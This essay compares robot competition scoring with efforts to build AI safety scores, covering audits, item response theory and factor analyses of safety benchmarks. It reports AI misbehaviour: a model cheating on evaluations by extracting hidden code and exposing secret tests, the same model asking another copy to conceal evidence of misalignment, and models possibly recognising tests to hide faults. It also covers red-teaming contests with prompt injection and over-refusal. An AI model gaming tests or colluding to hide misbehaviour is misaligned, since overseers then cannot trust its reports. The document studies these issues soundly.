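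According to RoCKIn's *Benchmarking*, the measurements include the percentage of objects a robot identified correctly, the error in its estimate of an object's position and the percentage of spoken words it misunderstood. Infrared cameras tracked markers on the robots, so testers could compare a robot's true position with its own estimate.

Module benchmarks and whole-robot benchmarks can't replace each other. A robot with the best grasping module in the competition might still never deliver a cup because it always parks just out of reach, and only a test of the whole robot would reveal that. But engineers can't tell from a failed delivery which module to repair, or from a successful one which module is closest to failing.

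Lima and colleagues propose using both sets of results to calculate how much each functionality contributes to a task. Their measure is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory and divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. A functionality's Shapley value is the amount it raises the score when functionalities are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose a robot with only navigation earns 40 points on a task, a robot with only grasping earns none, and a robot with both earns 100. If navigation is added first, it contributes 40 points and grasping contributes 60. If grasping is added first, it contributes nothing and navigation contributes 100. On average, navigation contributes 70 points and grasping 30. These proportions happen to match those in the RoboCup@Home example, but here they come from scores rather than the organisers' estimates. The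 drawback is that each combination of functionalities needs a score, and nine functionalities can form 512 combinations.

### How RoCKIn ranked the robots

For each task, RoCKIn's organisers wrote three lists: disqualifying behaviours, which a robot must not show; achievements, which it should reach; and penalising behaviours, which it should avoid. They then ranked the robots in four steps:

1. A robot that shows any disqualifying behaviour goes into class 0, the lowest, and its scoring stops there.
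2. Every other robot goes into the class that matches its number of achievements, and a higher class always ranks above a lower one.
3. Within a class, the robot with fewer penalties ranks higher.
4. If two robots in a class have the same number of penalties, the faster one ranks higher, unless the task already treats time as an achievement or a penalty.

Consider three imaginary robots:

| Robot | Achievements | Penalties | Disqualifying act | Class | Place |
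|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | No | 4 | 1st |
| B | 3 | 0 | No | 3 | 2nd |
| C | 4 | Not counted | Yes | 0 | 3rd |

Robot A would still have won with thirty penalties. Penalties only affect the ranking between robots in the same class, so no number of them can outweigh a single achievement. Lima and colleagues present this as a key property of the system because it guarantees that a robot that completes a task and isn't disqualified ranks above one that completes only part of it.

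Whether this is the right priority depends on what the penalties are for. If robot A bumped into the furniture three times, its owner might prefer robot B, which left one job undone but hit nothing. A points system would need a number for how bad a bump is. If an achievement earns 10 points and a penalty loses 2, A beats B by 34 to 30, but if a penalty loses 4, B wins by 30 to 28. RoCKIn's rule needs no such number, but it still involves a value judgement that getting one more thing done is worth any number of lesser faults.

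Disqualification reverses the priority because it is a *veto rule*, under which one sufficiently bad result fails the robot whatever else it did. Robot C earned as many achievements as Robot A, but its disqualification puts it in the lowest class, along with any robot that never left the starting line.

The organisers therefore use most of their judgement in deciding which list a behaviour belongs on. If they moved bumping into furniture from the penalties to the disqualifying behaviours, robot A would fall from first place to class 0 and robot B would win, even though neither robot had behaved differently.

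### Single runs and single rankings

RoboCup@Home ran many of its tests only once. Suppose one robot completes a phase 80% of the time and another 60%. In a single run, the better robot succeeds and the other fails 32% of the time, the reverse happens 12% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Chess testers could reduce the effect of luck by playing hundreds of games. Robot tests are harder to repeat because they need an apartment, referees and an audience, and testers can't recreate the same noise and crowd.

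Iocchi and colleagues planned to repeat the tests more often, as RoCKIn had done. The European Robotics League, which continued RoCKIn's work, required teams to enter at least two tournaments a year and ranked them on their best two results. Under this rule, a bad result does less harm to a team that enters often, but that team also has more chances to score well by luck.

Iocchi and colleagues estimated the functionality weights from experience, and they admit that the right weights would vary from robot to robot. Navigation may be the easy part of a phase for a robot with an excellent map and a poor camera, but the hard part for another robot. The functionality weights don't determine who wins, but the number of points each phase is worth does, and the organisers choose that too.

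Scoring by completion can also hide large differences in quality. *Synthetical Benchmarking of Service Robots* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes a contest at RoboCup 2015 in which robots had to drive in a straight line and turn on the spot while carrying up to 20 kg. All ten teams completed this stage, so they would have tied if scored on completion alone. Motion-capture cameras showed that the unloaded robots were off by 3.7 mm per metre on average, while the best was off by only 0.5 mm.

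The organisers still had to combine these detailed measurements into one ranking, as any competition must to name a winner. They gave a weight of 0.2 to the results without a load, 0.3 to those with 10 kg and 0.5 to those with 20 kg, plus a bonus for teams that tried a heavier load. Different weights could have favoured a different robot. RoboCup@Home likewise adds up results from very different tests, including open demonstrations that judges or rival teams mark, and decides the winner by combining earlier scores with a jury's verdict on the final.

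Cheng and colleagues consider this a serious disadvantage for benchmarking. Teams that want to rank well may exploit weaknesses in the rules and settle for a robot that suits the contest but isn't much good elsewhere.

### Competitions compared with benchmarks

The computer scientist Anthony Cohn raises the same worry in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter he wrote for the OECD. He thinks competitions have led to much progress in AI but more often produce small improvements than new ideas. Like the critics of computer chess, he also worries that competitions draw researchers away from fundamental work. Benchmarks have a similar fault, since researchers may work on raising the score rather than on AI in general.

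A benchmark takes little effort to use once it exists, and earlier results are available for comparison. A competition takes much more effort and may need a sponsor, but its organisers can design problems for the purpose. Outsiders set the test, rather than a system's developers, and entrants often meet afterwards to discuss what went wrong. Cohn adds that robot competitions are among the few that test several aspects of AI working together.

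A competition must also be neither too easy nor too hard. Cohn cites a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. No program did well enough in the first round to reach the second. Language models later scored about 90% on a set of such questions, and researchers soon called for more probing tests. RoboCup@Home could avoid both extremes because its organisers adjusted the difficulty every year.

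Cohn suggests judging systems on several conflicting criteria to discourage teams from tuning them to the test, since no system can be optimised for all the criteria at once. This should help, but less once the organisers publish a formula that combines the criteria, because teams can then optimise for the formula. Under RoCKIn's rule, for instance, a team would do better to accept any number of penalties if that gained it one more achievement.

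Cohn's other suggestion, to keep some tests unseen, doesn't have this weakness. RoboCup@Home has used a version of it since 2010 in its General Purpose Service Robot test, where a computer program generates a random command and a referee reads it to the robot. Teams can't script a task they learn about only when the test starts. This is the test that measures cognition, and its best score in 2014 was 31%, by far the lowest of the nine.

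### Scoring people who test AI systems

In red-teaming competitions, people try to make AI systems break their rules so that developers can find weaknesses before someone exploits them. Gray Swan runs these contests on a public platform called the Arena. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company's largest contest yet opened in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

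In Gray Swan's *dangerous reasoning*, another Arena contest, the competitors are the people testing the models. They earn one credit for each forbidden behaviour they draw out of each model. Repeating a success with the same behaviour on the same model earns nothing more, so the rule rewards people who find many different weaknesses over those who keep returning to one. Speed breaks ties, as it does in RoCKIn, and the first person to draw out every behaviour in a round from a given model gets a bonus.

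The mobile operators' association GSMA treats failed attempts much as RoCKIn treats penalties. Under the rules of its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, failed attempts do not directly lower an entrant's score, but if two entrants tie, the one with the higher success rate ranks first. The Arena also has a form of disqualification. According to Kahn, a person must direct each AI agent under test, and if Gray Swan catches someone ignoring an agent's misbehaviour, it bars them from that contest and all later ones.

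The attempts that rank the entrants can also help compare the AI systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models in an earlier Arena competition. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised their order so that entrants wouldn't simply target a familiar one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others. All 13 would have scored zero under an all-or-nothing rule like the one RoboCup@Home gave up in 2008.

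## What are the reasons for wanting one AI safety score?

The case for a single AI safety score is mostly practical. The organisers of RoboCup@Home kept separate scores for nine abilities, but they still had to name one winner. Similarly, an AI company has to decide whether to release a model, a customer has to pick one, and funders of safety research want to know whether last year's money helped. The refusal table, in which three very different imaginary models all averaged 50%, makes this case look weaker than it is.

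### A target to compete on

In *Race to the Top*, Duan (2022) argues that AI safety needs benchmarks so that the field can track its progress and focus on work that produces results. Researchers who use the same benchmark can compare methods directly, instead of each testing on their own examples.

The title refers to competition between companies. Duan assumes that the leading developers want their models to be both impressive and safe, and that they will spend more on safety if it helps them look impressive. A widely accepted benchmark would let a developer boast about ranking first in safety, as it now does about ranking first in coding, and its rivals would have to respond. Duan expects this to work across borders too, particularly in China, because a contest over scores looks more like science than politics. A numerical score would also limit the discretion of auditors, who may be incompetent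 or too close to the companies they inspect.

Duan wants several benchmarks rather than one, and advises against putting "safety" in a benchmark's name because a word like "honesty" implies less. The argument about competition is stronger for a single score, though. Suppose ten developers compete on ten unrelated criteria, and every developer is equally likely to come first on each one. Each developer then has about a 65% chance of leading on at least one criterion (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and can advertise that result. With a single score, only one of the ten can claim to lead.

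Scores also let researchers automate part of their work. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which AI agents worked on *alignment*, which means making models behave as their developers intend. The agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method's score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance it closed. Raising a result from 60% to 80%, for example, would score 50%. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. Without a score, the agents would have had no quick way to tell which ideas worked.

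### Decisions that need a yes or a no

A developer either releases a model or doesn't, so somebody has to weigh its strengths against its faults even if nobody calculates a total. Suppose a new model refuses 96% of harmful requests, up from 90% for the old one, but answers only 85% of harmless requests, down from 95%. If harmful requests have the weight w and harmless ones 1 − w, the weighted average changes by

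6w − 10(1 − w) = 16w − 10

This is positive only if w is above 0.625. A manager who compares the models by a weighted average and prefers the new one has therefore given harmful requests more than 62.5% of the weight, perhaps without knowing it. A published formula would let customers and critics see and dispute that weight, as they can with the extra weight Artificial Analysis gives to refusals in its Safety Index.

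This is a good argument for publishing the weights, but a yes-or-no decision doesn't require an average. A developer could set a minimum for each criterion and release only models that meet them all. The minimums would also involve judgements about acceptable harm, so publishing them is just as important. But they don't determine which of two passing models is better, so a customer choosing between them must still weigh the criteria against each other.

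The pass mark also has to rise with the stakes. A score that is good enough for a chatbot may be far too low for an agent that can move a company's money. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### A single number for capability

Developers already compete on single scores for *capability*, or how well a model can do difficult tasks. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said that the frontier had "changed hands again" and that both Anthropic and Google cite the index.

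The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more elaborate example. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates it from results on 41 benchmarks. Models haven't all taken the same tests, so a plain average would depend on which ones a model happened to take. Epoch avoids this with *item response theory*, a group of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. A model with capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, has

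expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models close to its own level. The curve has the same shape as Elo's, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Common opponents linked chess programs that had never met, and models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks in much the same way.

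Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In one of its examples, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI because ARC-AGI has a larger α. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the resulting series to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

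After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it the top score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. People would like to be able to make this kind of statement about safety.

The index is easy for outsiders to read, but perhaps also easy to overinterpret. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. A later table from Epoch AI puts the two at 162.5 and 161.7, and gives each a range that has a 90% chance of containing its true position. The range is 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. These overlap so much that the data give little evidence of which model is ahead.

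The ranking also depends on the subject. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's separate scale for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on its scale for software engineering. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These are good reasons to publish the ranges and subject scores beside the total, as Epoch does, but weaker reasons to omit the total, since the index still tracks a field in which individual benchmarks keep saturating.

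### The closest things to a safety score

No safety index has comparable standing yet, although Stanford's HELM Safety averages the results of several benchmarks. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the overall score from an automated audit. An AI model called the auditor receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model, the judge, then evaluates what happened. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls this score very imperfect but the best alignment metric so far, and says it has helped to guide the company's work on reducing misbehaviour. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

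Anthropic includes an overall level of misaligned behaviour in its system cards, the technical and safety reports it publishes with new models. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5's level low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The measure covers both deception by the model and cooperation with users who want to misuse it. These problems have different victims, and two models could have the same overall level even if one mostly deceives and the other mostly cooperates with misuse.

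However, leaving out an overall score doesn't guarantee a fuller account. For the 5.2 versions of the same models, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that they did as well as or better than its recent models on "most alignment measures". A reader can't tell from this which measures were the exceptions or whether the losses were larger than the gains. They could learn the second from an overall score, and both from a full list of results.

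People outside the companies use audit results. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, took them as evidence that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all made progress during 2025, and that xAI was "a different story altogether". Anthropic also tested several of OpenAI's models in simulated settings in 2025 and judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It saw worrying behaviour from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, and some sycophancy in every model except o3. The overall verdict is easier to remember, but anyone planning to use GPT-4.1 also needed the specific findings about that model.

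The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies rather than models. Independent experts grade each developer in six areas, such as current harms and governance, and each company also gets an overall letter grade. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+, but no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. The grades may put pressure on a company's management, but they can't help anyone choose between two of its models.

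### Do audit scores measure the model?

An audit usually has no answer key, so a low score could reflect an aggressive auditor or a harsh judge as easily as an unsafe model. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, worked out how to check for this. Their example is a Norwegian public agency that has to choose a model although nobody has built a suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. Their tool, SimpleAudit, has a judge rate each of N scenarios from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The score is

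score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / 4N

where sᵢ is the rating for scenario i.

The first check tested whether the score could detect a known difference. It compared ordinary models with copies of the same size whose tendency to refuse had been removed, using eight Norwegian scenarios. With a capable enough auditor and judge, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time.

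They then varied the tested model, the auditor and the judge to see which affected the score most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tested model had an effect of 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25. Finally, they repeated the audits and found that one run of an ordinary model typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points, while an average of nine runs differed by 0.9.

An audit can produce a number that mostly reflects the model, but the auditor affects the score enough to make a permanent scale hard to maintain. When Gautam and colleagues used a much stronger auditor, it elicited failures from nearly every model, and the differences between the ordinary ones largely disappeared. Testers will want better auditors as models improve, and each replacement will make new scores incomparable with old ones.

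Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic that scores conversations on 38 dimensions, had mixed results on the same checks. The "concerning" dimension and some others passed every check. Several failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or never registered anything. Only about a third of the dimensions did much to distinguish the models, and these fell into a few clusters, some of which were about capability or how active the model was. A plain average of all 38 would therefore mix safety with other things and count near-duplicates several times. Petri lets users choose the dimensions and how to combine them. Gautam and colleagues accept this for a tool meant to discover problems, but they want users to commit to both choices before comparing successive releases.

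Gautam and colleagues also compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four matching sizes on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis had the higher average at every size, by between 0.8 and 14.2 points, and fewer critical failures overall. In the scenarios about language, though, it had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. The largest Borealis model outscored its Gemma counterpart but still performed poorly, scoring 43.7 out of 100 and failing critically in 15.3% of cases. They conclude that testers should report scores, differences, critical failures and uncertainty together instead of reducing them to a ranking. Their evidence comes from a small set of scenarios and a few model families, and removing refusals creates only one kind of unsafe model.

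### When the score becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The general version, *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

Suppose the official safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A developer's model refuses 90% of them and answers 95% of harmless requests. The developer then trains it to refuse almost anything that mentions drugs, weapons or hacking. The model now refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones. Its safety score has gone up by 8 points, but it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers may do this without meaning to cheat, since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

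Adding harmless requests to the score discourages over-refusal only if they get enough weight. If harmful requests count three times as much as harmless ones, over-refusal lowers the developer's score from 91.25 to 91. If they count four times as much, it raises the score from 91 to 92.4.

A *profile*, which gives a separate result for each criterion, would show the 98% and the 70% side by side, so readers would notice the problem whatever weights they prefer. Defenders of a single score can reply that developers can game a profile too. The 250 safe prompts in XSTest are public, and a developer could train a model to answer those while still refusing similar ones. The developer could do the same with every other published test, then put its best result in the headline. This reply is fair, because although separate results stop a gain on one criterion from hiding a loss on another, they don't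 help if the individual results are misleading.

A better protection is to check the model with a test that played no part in its training. Anthropic did this with its AI researchers' best method, which improved the benchmark results and also made the model safer under a Petri audit. But developers now also use audits to guide training. Leike reports that after Anthropic added training data against *agentic misalignment* (harmful behaviour by models acting as agents), the measured rate fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The models might have improved, or they might have learned to recognise the tests. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model became less aware and also less misaligned. This is some evidence against the second explanation, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test should have behaved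 worse.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic. It argues that current models often try to appear successful at a task, and that this would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. Both accounts could be right if audits are better at catching blackmail and deception in staged scenarios than at catching poor work that looks finished.

### Three results for one model

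METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered misleading successes when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests that would decide its result.

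METR had to decide what to do with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

At 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

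Under the usual rule, cheating scores zero even if the model could have done the task honestly, so the result may understate what Sol can do. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with tasks it may have been unable to solve. Leaving out the cheating attempts discards all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

None of these figures shows how often the model cheated. A less capable but honest model could also have a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and a company about to give an agent access to its systems would want to know which kind it was getting.

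According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a test question, evaluators could either mark it as a failure or pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded such a handover on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, so part of Fable 5's result came from Opus 4.8.

METR still reached a yes-or-no conclusion about Sol, judging that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, not on any of the three time horizons. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

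METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared such open misbehaviour, because a company that catches this would probably catch worse. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported that Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. A safety score would rise whether a model had stopped misbehaving or had learned to hide its misbehaviour, and METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell which had happened.

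## Is AI safety one quantity?

A single scale for capability makes sense to the extent that models which do well on one benchmark also do well on others. If safety works the same way, a model that reliably refuses harmful requests should also tend to answer harmless ones, tell the truth and behave well as an agent. Several research groups tested this in 2026, mostly with item response theory. They applied the method to individual prompts, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index applies it to whole benchmarks.

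### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the two-parameter version of item response theory, the probability that an AI model gives the response a benchmark rewards is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is essentially Epoch's formula with different letters. Here θ (theta) is the AI model's *ability*, which on a refusal benchmark means its tendency to refuse. The item's difficulty is b, and a is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones.

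Suppose two prompts both have a difficulty of 1, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other has a discrimination of 0.5:

| Ability | Chance of passing, a = 2 | Chance of passing, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 12% | 38% |
| θ = 2 | 88% | 62% |

The stronger model is about 7.4 times as likely as the weaker one to pass the first prompt, but only about 1.6 times as likely to pass the second. A response to the first prompt is therefore much better evidence of which model gave it.

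*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) fitted this formula separately to six safety benchmarks. The estimated abilities ranked the models in almost the same order as plain pass rates did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, but they also separated models with nearly identical pass rates. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of the items, yet the abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Pass rates this close can still mean very different numbers of failures, since a model that passes 95.7% of items fails 43 per thousand and a model that passes 99.9% fails one per thousand.

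None of this proves that each benchmark measures one thing, because the formula assumes a single ability and will produce a score for it from any set of items. A test that mixed 200 refusal prompts with 200 spelling questions would still give every model a θ. Spagliardi and colleagues accept that safety may not be a single trait, since a model could refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. They also warn that the difficulties and discriminations apply only to the group of models that took the test.

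### How to tell one factor from two

A *latent factor* is an unobserved dimension along which models differ. *Factor analysis* infers latent factors from the correlations between scores. Two scores with a correlation of 1 or −1 fall on a perfect straight line, rising together at 1 and moving in opposite directions at −1. A correlation of 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

If a single factor links all the benchmarks, each benchmark has a *loading*, which is its correlation with that factor. Any two benchmarks should then correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. For any four benchmarks A, B, C and D, it follows that

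r(A,B) × r(C,D) = r(A,C) × r(B,D)

because each side multiplies the same four loadings. Now suppose that A and B correlate at 0.8, C and D also correlate at 0.8, and every other pair correlates at 0.1. The left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.01, so a single factor can't explain these scores. Two factors can, one behind A and B and the other behind C and D.

Real correlations never fit such an equation exactly. Researchers therefore measure how badly one factor fits and how much each additional factor helps.

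### Three factors in eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues report what they believe is the largest study of this kind. They ran eight safety benchmarks, totaling 5,255 items, on up to 192 models. Their factor analysis, published in August 2026, covers the 134 models that had a valid score on every item they kept.

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. With one factor, a measure of misfit called RMSEA was 0.32, whereas a close fit conventionally requires a value below 0.06. Another measure, the CFI, should be at least 0.95, and it was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. The researchers chose three and named them after the benchmarks in each group:

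- *Refusal strictness* links three benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end.
- *Truthfulness* links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a set of prompts that models should decline.
- *Contextual harm* links AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so a model's readiness to refuse barely predicts how truthful it is. Refusal strictness was more closely related to contextual harm, with a correlation of 0.65, but the two are far from identical.

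The names need some caution, because Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal, yet neither ended up in the refusal group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not necessarily as validated constructs. The three groups also match the scoring methods. Language models judged the responses on all four benchmarks in the first group, the second group used a classifier and a measure of text similarity, and both benchmarks in the third used simple text matching. Some of the separation between the factors could therefore come from the scoring methods rather than from the models' behaviour.

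The number of factors is also less certain than the need for more than one. A second version of the researchers' test for counting factors supported two instead of three. When they analysed all the items directly, without first calculating an ability for each benchmark, one criterion again favoured two. Predictions for models left out of the fitting improved a lot with a second dimension, less with a third and only slightly with a fourth. RMSEA did not reach its target with any number of factors. The researchers' firm conclusion is that there are at least two factors.

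Measuring three abilities need not take much more testing than measuring one. The researchers picked 25 informative items for each factor, 75 in total, or less than 2% of the suite. On models not used to choose the items, the short tests reproduced the full rankings with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm.

### The trade-off between refusing and answering

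HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the two mostly counts the same behaviour twice. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and models pass by answering them. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are between −0.67 and −0.77.

The correlations are negative because a readiness to refuse helps a model on some of the benchmarks and hurts it on others. A model that refuses readily passes many items on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but it also turns down many of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Early Llama 2 results on XSTest suggested the same pattern, and the correlations show it across 134 models.

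The negative correlation of −0.77 leaves about 41% of the variance in one score unexplained by the other (1 − 0.77² ≈ 0.41), so some models can beat others on both. The correlation also compares different models, so it can't show what happens when a developer improves a single model. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra handles both kinds of request better than its predecessor is compatible with the correlation. If more developers manage this, the correlation could weaken in later groups of models.

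The trade-off makes it hard to combine these three benchmarks into one score. Their average pairwise correlation is −0.18, so a plain average combines scores that partly cancel out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues raised the average correlation to 0.78 by reversing OR-Bench-Hard, but this counts refusing a harmless request as a pass. After the reversal, 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the ranking with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

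The reversed average is a better measurement than the plain average because it measures refusal strictness consistently. But it is a worse safety score, since a model that refuses everything would rank first. The plain average gives credit for answering harmless requests, but it doesn't measure any single tendency. Statistics can show whether several scores reflect one dimension, but people still have to decide which direction along it is better, or whether a middle value is best.

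The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA conflicted in a similar way. The first tests whether models still refuse harmful requests written in unusual styles. Both count as safety benchmarks, but their scores had a correlation of −0.56, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

### Is refusal itself one quantity?

The refusal of harmful requests may have only one dimension even if safety as a whole has several. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this narrower idea in October, using published results from HELM Safety, the Stanford project that averages several benchmarks into one safety score.

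Four datasets in HELM Safety could plausibly measure refusal, but three were saturated, including SimpleSafetyTests, the set of 100 prompts from 2023. Average pass rates on these three were between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, so the researchers analysed its results for 81 models on 398 items. The items are 199 direct harmful requests (*standard*), 99 that place the request in a longer scenario (*contextual*) and 100 that ask for copyrighted text, such as a passage from a book (*copyright*).

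The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical descriptions to the rest and used each one to predict the hidden responses. They repeated this with five different random splits. They scored the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the description gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The last column of the table converts each log-loss into the constant probability that would produce it:

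| Description of the responses | Log-loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter formula | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, same discrimination for every item | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one for each topic of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

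A single dimension predicts less accurately because it gives each AI model one ability score for behaviours that vary separately. If a model is good at standard requests and bad at copyright ones, its score falls between the two, so the prediction is too low for the standard items and too high for the copyright items. Giving each chess program one Elo rating similarly mispredicts games when program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

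The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the benefit of extra dimensions. The two-parameter formula is more flexible than the version with equal discriminations but predicted much worse, so part of its error probably comes from a poor fit rather than a missing dimension. The fairest comparison is with the best one-dimensional description, at 0.322, and three dimensions still did better than that in all five splits. Seven dimensions were barely better than three, so the analysis shows that one dimension is too few but not how many are needed.

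### What the copyright items show

The standard and contextual abilities correlated at 0.785. Copyright correlated less with both, at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised during training, whereas safely handling a request for help with a crime depends on recognising the request as harmful and declining it.

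Two hypothetical models could both score 75% while failing different items. The first passes every standard and contextual item but fails every copyright item. The second passes every copyright item but complies with 100 of the 298 standard and contextual requests. A company worried about lawsuits over song lyrics might prefer the second model, but one worried about its model helping with weapons should prefer the first.

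The researchers then removed the copyright items and compared one dimension with two, using the two-parameter formula for both. The log-loss was 0.293 with one dimension and 0.278 with two. Two dimensions predicted better in every split, but the gap of 0.015 is much smaller than the gap of 0.064 on the full set between the best one-dimensional description and the three-dimensional one. Most of the evidence against a single dimension therefore seems to come from the copyright items. The remaining gap might be smaller with a better one-dimensional description, since the two-parameter formula was the weakest of the three on the full set.

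This is a fault in HarmBench's total, but users can partly fix it by reporting the copyright results separately. The remaining results come fairly close to measuring one tendency.

### Comparing developers

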